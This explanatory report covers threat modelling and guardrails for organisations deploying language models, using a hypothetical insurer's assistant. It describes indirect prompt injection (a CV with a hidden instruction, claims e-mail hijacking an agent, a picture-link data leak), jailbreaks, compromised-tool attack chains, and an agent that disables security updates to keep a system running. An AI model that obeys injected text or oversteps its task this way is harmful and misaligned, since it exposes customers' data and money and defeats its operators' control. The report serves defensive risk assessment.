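# Guardrails and safe adoption of language models in organisations: threat models and what they miss

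## What does an organisation take on when it deploys a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. Organisations use these models as chat assistants, which answer questions, and as agents, systems in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Few organisations build the model themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that a small number of general models supports a wide range of applications, and that the company that trains the model is often not the one that builds the application. In this report, the provider is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

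Unlike the rest of an organisation's software, a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Before opening the model to customers or staff, a careful organisation writes a threat model, which states what it wants to protect, from whom or what, and how harm could occur. It usually adds guardrails, which are checks outside the model's own training that inspect, change or block its inputs or outputs. It also sets rules for what the system may read and do.

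A hypothetical household insurer builds an assistant to help with claims, in three stages. At stage A the assistant answers policy questions. At stage B it also reads claim files and incoming e-mail. At stage C it updates claims, sends e-mail and pays claims up to £500.

### From the question to the reply

A customer opens the chat window on the insurer's website and asks whether the policy covers damage from a burst pipe. Before the model receives the question, the insurer's application assembles a longer text. This text begins with the system prompt, which gives the deployer's standing instructions: discuss household insurance only, give no legal advice, and answer from the policy wording that follows. Any earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the customer's new message. Together these make up the context window, which is everything the model reads at once.

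The application sends the text to the model, which in the insurer's case runs on the provider's servers. Software there splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model uses the whole sequence to compute how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the reply is complete. It then sends the reply back to the insurer's application, which displays it.

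Guardrails can check the messages sent to a model or the replies it produces. Many are classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category such as allowed or blocked. An input check might stop a message that asks for help with a fraudulent claim, and an output check might hold back a reply that promises cover the policy does not give. At stage A, a failure does damage through what the model says, which can be expensive if a customer relies on it.

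### Reading files and taking actions

No system prompt can answer a customer's question about the progress of a kitchen claim, so Stage B adds retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the context window so that the model can answer from them. This is also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application searches the claim store, finds the loss adjuster's report and the plumber's latest e-mail, and copies both into the window alongside the customer's question. Retrieval is attractive largely because, as NIST notes, an organisation can change the information available to the system without retraining the model. But the plumber's words are now in the same window as the insurer's instructions, and so may be those of anyone else who writes to the claims department.

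Stage C adds tool calls. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is now a structured request that other software carries out. To settle the plumber's invoice, the model writes the name of the payment tool, the claim number, the payee and the amount. The payment software executes the request and returns a result, which the application adds to the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent repeats this loop as often as the task requires.

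| Stage | What the assistant does | Whose text enters the context window | What a bad output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers policy questions | The insurer's and the customer's | Misinform a customer |
| B | Also reads claim files and incoming e-mail | Also that of adjusters, repairers, solicitors and strangers | Also disclose what is in a claim file |
| C | Also updates claims, sends e-mail and pays claims up to £500 | Also whatever the tools return | Also falsify a record, send data out or pay the wrong person |

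The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance also counts memory and planning among the parts of an agent, and warns that data from tools and memory greatly expand the attack surface once they enter the context window. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Stage C moves money and handles files about people's homes and losses, so on a plain reading it falls outside that advice. An insurer that goes ahead has to show that its limits on the agent bring the task within it.

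### One stream of tokens

A claims handler can easily distinguish the insurer's instructions, a customer's question and a plumber's letter in the context window, but the model receives them all as a single sequence of tokens. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the consequences by contrasting language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He wrote it for security staff who think they have met the problem before.

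SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A website that looks up a customer by name combines a fixed command with whatever the visitor typed. If the programmer joins the two directly, a visitor can type something that the database treats as a further command, and so read or change records. Programmers have known about this flaw, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years, and parameterised queries fix it. The program sends the command and the typed value separately, and the database engine never interprets the value as a command. This works because the engine distinguishes between commands, which it executes, and data, which it stores or uses in a query.

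A language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce, only the next token, as David C puts it. Developers can mark which passages are data, train the model to give priority to instructions, or screen for suspicious text, and all of these can help. But they add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so he thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have the complete fix that SQL injection has. NIST calls the two flaws similar, which is mostly compatible with his view because NIST is comparing their cause, the mixing of data and instructions in one channel, and he is comparing their remedies. The remedy matters more to a deployer, because a security team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and none is available.

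Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the point into a theorem. Imagine an observer who sees the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted content, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

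where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the numbers for the two kinds of text differ. It is 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they are identical. A distance of 0.98 would still leave one wrong guess in a hundred. For single tokens the overlap is certain, because a word such as "should" occurs in instructions and in data and gets the same numbers in both. Deeper in the model the numbers also reflect the surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it, which is a real weakness, since that is where the model's decisions take shape.

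Their claim rules out a perfect guarantee but leaves open how often a good model fails. It also does not apply to designs in which software outside the model decides whether an action goes ahead. If the insurer writes its £500 limit into the system prompt, the limit is just more text in the model's input, whereas payment software that refuses anything above £500 enforces the limit whatever the model has read.

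Measurements support this, with some qualifications. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine then state-of-the-art models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not separate them, and neither prompt wording nor further training produced a model that was both reliable and still useful.

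Those models are old now. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports a more recent test, which involves no attacker. It gave 20 models 300 editing tasks, each made up of a request, a pasted text and, on the next line, a stray remark by the user that asked for nothing. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19.0% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 32.0%. One model inserted a user's aside about having barely slept into the technical question it was revising.

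Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly improve any model's results, but putting explicit markers around the pasted text did so for 19 of the 20 models. With markers, the error rate fell to 2.0% for Opus and 11.7% for GPT. When the researchers also told the models to leave out everything beyond the markers, the rate dropped to zero for Opus and GPT but stayed at 12.0% for Mistral Small 3.2, a smaller model. The test messages were constructed and used a pool of only 24 casual remarks, so these rates do not show how often the mistake happens in ordinary use.

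The improvement from markers is large enough that a deployer should use them. It is unclear how far it carries over to hostile text, because the remarks in this test were harmless and nobody was trying to get round the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. Pant and colleagues explain that this is because a marker is made of tokens in the same channel, and someone else can forge it. Panthi and colleagues also found that most models absorbed a remark more often when it suited the pasted text, such as a code comment after code. If that tendency extends to retrieved documents, a line in a repairer's e-mail that reads like claims-handling guidance would be the hardest for the insurer's assistant to keep apart.

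Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a rotation to the numbers that represent data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently as an instruction and as data. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its main training, and the modified models separated instructions from data better in tests, even without special safety training. The method makes a model less likely to mistake data for instructions but doesn't rule it out, and an insurer that rents a hosted model cannot install it.

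### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid. For example, a customer in stage A succeeds if they get the assistant to coach them through a false claim. Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the deployer's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it appears in other content the model reads. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, since one message can both override the system prompt and extract forbidden material.

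In indirect injection, as NIST describes it, the attacker is a third party who never touches the application and only needs to be able to alter something it will later read. The user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs against a job description. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV, and the system approves them. The insurer at stage A is barely exposed to this, because it wrote everything in the context window except the customer's own messages. From stage B onwards, an attacker only needs to send an e-mail to the claims address.

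The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection tops the August 2026 edition, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Recorded cases are still relatively few, as the headline indicates. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as grounded in thousands of real AI security incidents, but the top ranking seems to reflect what practitioners expect more than a count of losses.

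### What the provider controls and what the deployer controls

The provider controls the model's training, including the refusals built into it. If it hosts the model, it also runs any filters on its own servers. The deployer controls the system prompt, the data that retrieval can reach, who may use the assistant, and the tools and their permissions. Neither can do the other's part, since training cannot supply the insurer's £500 limit or determine which claims a particular customer may see, and the insurer cannot retrain a hosted model to resist injection.

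The division of responsibility between provider and deployer depends on how the provider releases the model. Some providers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a deployer can run the model on its own machines. An insurer that does this doesn't have the provider's hosted filters and has to supply its own. If it also trains the model further on its claims correspondence, it takes on part of the provider's work and should test again whether the model refuses the requests it should.

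ASD's ACSC divides the duties more finely, among developers, vendors and operators of agents. Its advice on secure design is mainly for developers, while its advice on threat modelling, guardrails at deployment, monitoring and privileges is mainly for vendors and operators. An insurer that builds its own assistant on a rented model is both developer and operator, so both sets of advice apply to it.

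The deployer has most influence over the outcome through the permissions it grants. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs, and ASD's ACSC holds that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Its everyday examples of excessive access are a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. The insurer would be granting excessive access if its stage B assistant could open the whole claim store while answering one customer's question about one kitchen.

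NIST suggests that deployers design systems on the assumption that a model may leak sensitive data it can access and take undesirable actions available to it. David C, who regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", measures the stakes at stage C by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after it has reduced what it can. The insurer can cap each payment at £500, but its total loss is uncapped unless it also limits the number of payments.

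## Which threat models do organisations use?

A usable threat model for a small deployment fits on one page. The insurer begins stage A by listing what it wants to protect: its customers' understanding of their cover, the money it sets aside for claims, the personal details people type into the chat, and the service itself. For each of these, it asks who or what could do damage, including accidental causes, since a model that misreads a clause can cost the insurer as much as a fraudster can. It then works out where each problem could start and how it could lead to a loss, before choosing controls. Finally, it records the remaining risk, and a named manager either accepts that risk or decides not to launch.

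A team that chooses controls before listing threats can easily buy a filter and then list only the threats that the filter stops.

| What to protect | Who or what could harm it | Entry point | Route to harm | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' understanding of their cover | The model's own mistake | An ordinary question | The assistant promises cover the policy does not give, and the customer relies on it | Replies that quote the clause; an output check for promises of cover | Some wrong answers pass the check |
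| The claims budget | A dishonest customer | A chat message | A jailbreak yields coaching for a false claim | The provider's refusals; an input check; a claims handler who examines the claim | The customer finds coaching elsewhere |
| Personal details | Anyone who can read the transcripts | Bank or health details typed into the chat | The details sit in logs at the insurer and the provider | Redaction; short retention; few people with access | Exposure until deletion |
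| The service and its budget | Someone running a script | Many long messages | The bill rises and customers cannot get through | Limits on message length, request rate and daily spending | The spending limit shuts out honest customers |
| The policy wording in the system prompt | A careless member of staff | The page where staff edit the prompt | An outdated wording goes live and makes every answer about it wrong | A second person's approval; test questions before release | Both people miss the same error |

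Two of the five rows involve no attacker. In the row on false claims, the most dependable control is the claims handler, a role that long predates the assistant. No row deals with text from strangers, which arrives only at stage B. The table also assumes, for instance, that the assistant cannot open claim files and that the chat window displays only plain text. The insurer should write such assumptions beside the table, and has to redo the table if one stops being true.

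### What the published frameworks are for

A table like this includes only the threats its writers thought of. Published frameworks help fill the gaps, but they serve different purposes even though they share some vocabulary.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks its entries by priority. It has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). The table below gives the 2026 and 2025 rankings. Its last column shows the stage at which each entry first becomes a serious concern for the insurer.

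| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong | Insurer's stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | A from customers, B from strangers |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it | B |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | B for reading, C for acting |
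| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is faulty, or someone has tampered with it | A |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves | B |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service | A |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible output influences a person or another program | A |
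| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other material meant to stay out of sight | A |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search behind retrieval returns a planted document, or one the user may not see | B |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | A |

The embeddings in the ninth entry are lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare passages for similarity. Hidden context exposure was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025. OWASP broadened it to cover everything the application places in the context window that the user can't see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. It also widened several other entries instead of adding new ones. For example, prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio.

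The insurer finds risks on this list that its own table leaves out. It had not considered that the provider might replace the model with a new version that answers differently, or that a customer might extract the system prompt. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports advice that developers should assume users can discover hidden context and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it. The insurer can easily follow this advice because its system prompt holds little beyond the public wording of a policy.

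The 2026 edition covers the model as a component inside an application. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders refer readers to a separate list once the model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory between sessions and consequences downstream. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells AI security software, gives three questions for locating this boundary. Can the component call tools or invoke other systems? Does it carry anything over from one session to the next? What can it write to, and what depends on that? At stage A, the insurer's answers are no, no and nothing. The answers are the same at stage B as long as the application does the searching and the assistant keeps no notes. At stage C, the assistant can write to the claims record, the outgoing mail and the payment system.

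OWASP first published its separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on December 9, 2025. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, its subjects include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. Goal hijacking would cover an e-mail that diverts the insurer's agent from settling a claim to a task the sender chose. Organisations that deploy agents need both lists, because an agent still contains a language model and has all of that model's weaknesses.

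MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics (the attacker's aims at each step), techniques (ways of achieving those aims) and case studies. ATLAS does not rank attacks by priority. Security teams use it to write out an attack from beginning to end, to check whether their monitoring would detect each step, and to label test results so that other teams can compare them.

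NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, applies its general AI Risk Management Framework to generative models. The profile's twelve risks extend well beyond security and include confident false statements, harmful bias, loss of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The profile is therefore more useful to whoever assigns responsibility for the assistant than to the engineer who configures it. It also predates most business use of agents, which NIST has since begun to address separately. An August 2025 concept paper proposed sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, and NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

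The guidance that ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies published in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five groups by origin:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from letting someone else take over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as software that checks a permission once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running, which disables security updates to avoid restarts.
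- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components, where one agent's false output becomes another's input.
- Accountability risks concern whether the organisation can establish afterwards what happened and who answers for it.

The agencies do not rank these groups, and their worked scenarios usually combine several. This suits a team planning stage C, which has to look at how parts of a system interact, but it is less useful to a team with a week and a fixed budget that wants to know where to start. That team can start from OWASP's ranking, so it matters how OWASP arrived at it.

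### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP based every earlier edition on practitioners' votes. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs. OWASP ran classifiers on the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The project's leaders gave the votes three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

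For OWASP's 2026 top ten, the practitioner vote and the incident record gave similar results for sensitive information disclosure and the rise of excessive agency, but sharply different results for two other entries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, a gap that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as the widest on the list. Misinformation finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

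The weights by themselves do not fully account for this order. Suppose that OWASP had simply averaged ranks. An entry that came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents, roughly the position of misinformation, would score

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

which fits its seventh place. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would score

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

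If sensitive information disclosure came second in both the vote and the incident data, it would score 2 and take first place. It did not take first place, so something else must have kept injection on top. Voters may have preferred injection by a wide margin, and the method may have counted that margin. This would fit ReversingLabs' account, in which the balance of vote and incidents determined every position. Or the leaders may have used their own judgement, which is closer to Invicti's account, in which injection kept its place mainly because of how the leaders explained its low incident count. In either case, the incident data did not help put injection first.

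### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean cases reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the risk. Several vendors' articles repeat this as settled. It is plausible, but other causes would leave the same trace, and it helps to write out what has to happen before an injection appears in the count:

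recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share published × share filed as injection

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous step. OWASP's explanation concerns the share that succeed, but halving any other factor would reduce the count by as much as halving this one.

Attackers may have made few serious attempts because, until recently, there was little to gain. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a maker of password and access software, told ReversingLabs that most applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that agents had become the norm by 2026. A thief has no reason to inject prompts into a chat assistant that cannot make payments. If this is the main reason the count is low, it will rise as more organisations reach the equivalent of stage C, whatever filters they install.

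Deployers may also fail to notice successful injections. In one scenario in the ASD's ACSC guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. An organisation in that position might record the incident as a payment error or not record it at all.

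Which incidents are counted depends heavily on which databases OWASP chose. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use, so that all of them can install the fix. The insurer's assistant is not a shared product, so if the insurer's staff found and blocked an injection in a repairer's e-mail, they would have little reason to tell anyone. A database of AI harms depends largely on cases that reach the public, and a customer who receives a false answer knows about it and can complain to a newspaper. This difference would move injection down the ranking and misinformation up even if nobody had any defences.

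Rankings of threats also depend on what counts as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public collection, counts disclosed vulnerabilities, credible attacks demonstrated by researchers and reproducible findings by security testers, as well as real exploitation. It includes one entry for each probe in garak, Nvidia's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses. Researchers demonstrate prompt injection constantly, so a ranking from a collection built on these rules would probably place it much higher, even if the number of victims were the same.

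The last factor is how the classifiers sorted each record. An injected instruction that releases a claim file is both an injection and a disclosure. If the classifiers gave each record only one label, or if the public report described only the loss, the case would count as disclosure. That could also help explain why disclosure ranked high among the incidents.

OWASP's explanation also fits poorly with an assessment of the defences from within OWASP. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, detection alone is unlikely to have kept injection out of the top ten. Limits on what a model can do after an injection might have kept it out, since an injection that does no harm rarely becomes a public incident. But in that case many injections still change the model's behaviour, and an organisation without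 such limits should expect losses.

OWASP could test its explanation with data from deployers. If defences work, deployers' logs should contain many blocked attempts and few successful ones, and well-defended organisations should lose less than poorly defended ones that face similar attackers. Public incident records cannot be used to check either prediction, because they contain no count of attempts or exposed systems. Defence probably explains part of the shortfall, but the choice of databases and the gaps in detection and reporting seem at least as likely to explain the rest. The low count is therefore equally weak evidence that filters work and that injection is rare.

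Misinformation may also be overcounted, because false answers are easy to spot and report, but the recorded cases did occur and it could still be a large problem. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, attributed the disagreement to the vote measuring what practitioners worry about and the incidents measuring what has caused harm. The insurer can use both. It should spend most of its effort on wrong answers at stage A and take injection seriously by stage B, regardless of how many incidents are public.

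### What a ranked list cannot show

The 2026 edition also arranges the ten entries in a second way, which is less prominent than the ranking and arguably more useful. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes this arrangement as a target with three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring contains conditions that carry an attack further: hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, improper output handling and excessive agency. The centre contains the losses, which are disclosure of information, runaway consumption and misinformation.

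In this scheme, the ranking compares things of different kinds. For example, it ranks prompt injection, which is a way in, against disclosure, which is a harm that can result. Taking one entry from each ring gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 possible routes, and the danger of a route depends on the combination. Misinformation is an exception, since a model can produce it without an attacker getting in.

At stage B, for example, the insurer might have three weaknesses that each look minor. Strangers can send e-mail that the assistant later reads. Retrieval sometimes returns passages from other customers' files, though the assistant normally ignores them. And the developers have changed the chat window to load pictures automatically from links in a reply. A reviewer who scored these separately might reasonably rate all three as low. Together, they could let a stranger's e-mail make the assistant leak another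 customer's details through a picture link. Two of the three fall under the entries ranked ninth and tenth, so a team that worked down the list and ran out of money after the fifth entry would have fixed neither, although fixing either one would have blocked this route.

ASD's ACSC describes a longer chain, involving several weaknesses, in a setting similar to the insurer's. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system continues to rely on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker compromises the scheduling component and uses those old decisions to reach account-management functions. Because the organisation has not properly separated its agents, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission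 at every request would have stopped the attack at the account functions, and better separation would have kept it from reaching refunds.

A ranking also gives a weakness the same position whatever the surrounding system can do. Suppose an e-mail containing a prompt injection reaches the insurer's assistant. If the assistant can only read one claim and reply to the customer who made it, the worst result is a false answer about that claim. If it can search all 40,000 claims, it can reveal any of them to the person in the chat. If it can also e-mail any address, it can send them to anyone. All three cases are prompt injection, which OWASP's list ranks first. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, told ReversingLabs that restricting a fooled agent to one record means "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Hayes has a commercial interest, but the difference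 between access to one claim and access to 40,000 supports his point.

OWASP's leaders try to make up for the ranking's limits by advising organisations, for all ten entries, to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects organisations to respond by adding one approval step after another. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is generated anew on every run, and that organisations would do better to detect failures quickly and adapt. The same problem affects threat models, since a team cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might choose, but it can list the few actions that would do the most harm. For the insurer, these include paying the wrong person, which is better prevented than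 detected quickly because by then the money has gone.

This suggests working forward from OWASP's list and backward from the worst outcomes. Respan recommends going through OWASP's entries and naming the feature of the application that makes each one reachable. If there is no such feature, either the entry is out of scope or the team has overlooked something. Respan also advises reporting untested categories as untested and recording the edition of the list, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. The insurer should then trace each of its worst outcomes back through the permissions and components that could lead to it, which is how it would find the picture link. It should repeat this whenever someone asks to widen a permission, even if the model, the system prompt and the filters stay the same.

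## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

A threat model that starts with an adversary leaves out a customer with an honest question, a claims handler who is behind on her files, and an agent completing its assigned task. All of them can cost the insurer money, and the logs will show only normal use.

Losses from mistakes in ordinary use also grow as the system is used more, whereas an attack causes losses only if someone attempts it and succeeds. If the insurer's assistant answers 20,000 questions about cover in a year and gets one in 200 wrong, it gives customers 100 false answers.

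### A wrong answer that someone relies on

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said the reduction was not available after travel. Moffatt booked flights there and back and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

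The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

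The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. He calculated that two bereavement fares would have cost C$979.48 and awarded C$650.88, the difference between that and the price paid. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

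The decision has limits as a precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it does not come from a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff without filing them, and gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. It did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case may not involve a language model. Whether it does makes little difference to liability, which depended on who published the answer.

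Preventing false answers works differently for scripted chatbots and language models. A scripted chatbot gives a false answer because someone wrote it or forgot to update it, and staff can find the sentence and correct it. A language model can invent a rule because it generates likely text, and many refund policies ask customers to send in a form within 90 days. The customer has no way to tell that the rule is invented. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy carries the same authority as a real one when it comes through a company's own support channel.

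Two German rulings reported in June 2026 also held organisations liable for what their AI systems told people. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations that its website's chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the other ruling held Google liable for its AI summaries of search results, and rejected its argument that users can check for themselves. None of these decisions binds a British court, but the insurer would be unwise to rely on a line under the chat window that asks customers to verify the answers.

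The sums could also be larger than an air fare. If the assistant wrongly confirms cover for a burst pipe, a customer may order £6,000 of repairs when they would otherwise have chosen a £2,000 job. The loss is £4,000 on the measure used in Moffatt, which puts the customer where they would have been without the false statement.

Reliance still has to be reasonable. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer of a small UK business who reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%. The chatbot issued a coupon code, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. The story is based on a social media post. It also belongs with the attacks, because the customer was trying to get an answer the business would not have wanted to give, whereas Moffatt asked a question and believed the reply.

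A filter for harmful content would not have blocked the reply to Moffatt. Such filters detect content such as threats, abuse or help with a crime, and this was a polite explanation of a refund form. The same words would have been correct at an airline that accepts late applications. Catching the mistake would have required comparing the reply with Air Canada's actual policy.

Air Canada could have prevented the mistake with ordinary editorial control. One person should be responsible for both the page and the chatbot's answers, and should run a set of test questions with known answers whenever either changes. A question about claiming after travel would have exposed the contradiction. The insurer already plans to have its assistant quote the relevant clause, which is better than a link because the customer sees the wording at once. But if the assistant writes "yes" above a clause that means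 "no", the insurer would have to argue that the customer should have read more carefully, much as Air Canada did. It is safer for the application to display approved wording, and for a claims handler to confirm the cover, when a question decides whether a claim succeeds. This is slower and loses some of the benefit of having an assistant, but misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident record.

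### Confidential data in the wrong tool

A claims handler has a nine-page report from a loss adjuster and a call with the customer in ten minutes. She pastes the report into a free chatbot, using her personal account, and gets a good summary. The report gives the customer's name and address, describes the faulty lock on the back door, and lists the valuables the burglars missed. The insurer has now passed all of this to a company it has no contract with. It doesn't know that this has happened, or how long that company will keep the text.

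Staff use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved is often called shadow AI. Most of the evidence on it comes from surveys, because organisations have little reason to publicise individual cases and often never discover them. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) covers shadow AI and is based on a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. It also sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour, as ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out.

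The study covered 17 industries in 16 countries and regions, and drew on 3,558 interviews. Incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43%, from 20% in the previous edition. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. ComplexDiscovery reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, 42% disrupted operations, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine.

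It is not entirely clear what the 43% is a percentage of. ComplexDiscovery gives it as a share of the organisations in the sample, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives it as a share of security incidents. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so neither reading means that 43% of companies in general have had such an incident, and the study can't show whether unapproved tools make a breach more likely.

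The increase is also hard to interpret. Each edition uses a different set of organisations, chosen by judgement rather than at random, and the sample leans towards those with mature security programmes. The governance figures are self-reported, and the researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, so many would have learned of an incident only by chance. A real rise is likely because people now use these tools much more, but the study can't establish a doubling. The extra $400,000 per breach may simply reflect the size of the organisations where shadow AI is common.

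In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. This is IBM's best-known figure on access controls, but it doesn't directly concern staff who paste data into outside tools. The report counts only attacks on an AI model or application as AI-related breaches. About 21% of the sample reported one, so the 92% represents roughly 116 organisations.

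Across the whole sample, IBM found that 40% used access controls on AI models and data, which leaves 60% that did not report doing so. If both figures answered the same question, the share without controls among organisations that had no AI-related breach would be

(0.60 − 0.21 × 0.92) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.51

or about half, compared with 92% among those that had one. This looks like strong evidence for access controls, but the two questions may well differ. An organisation that has just suffered a breach is also more likely to decide that its controls were not "proper".

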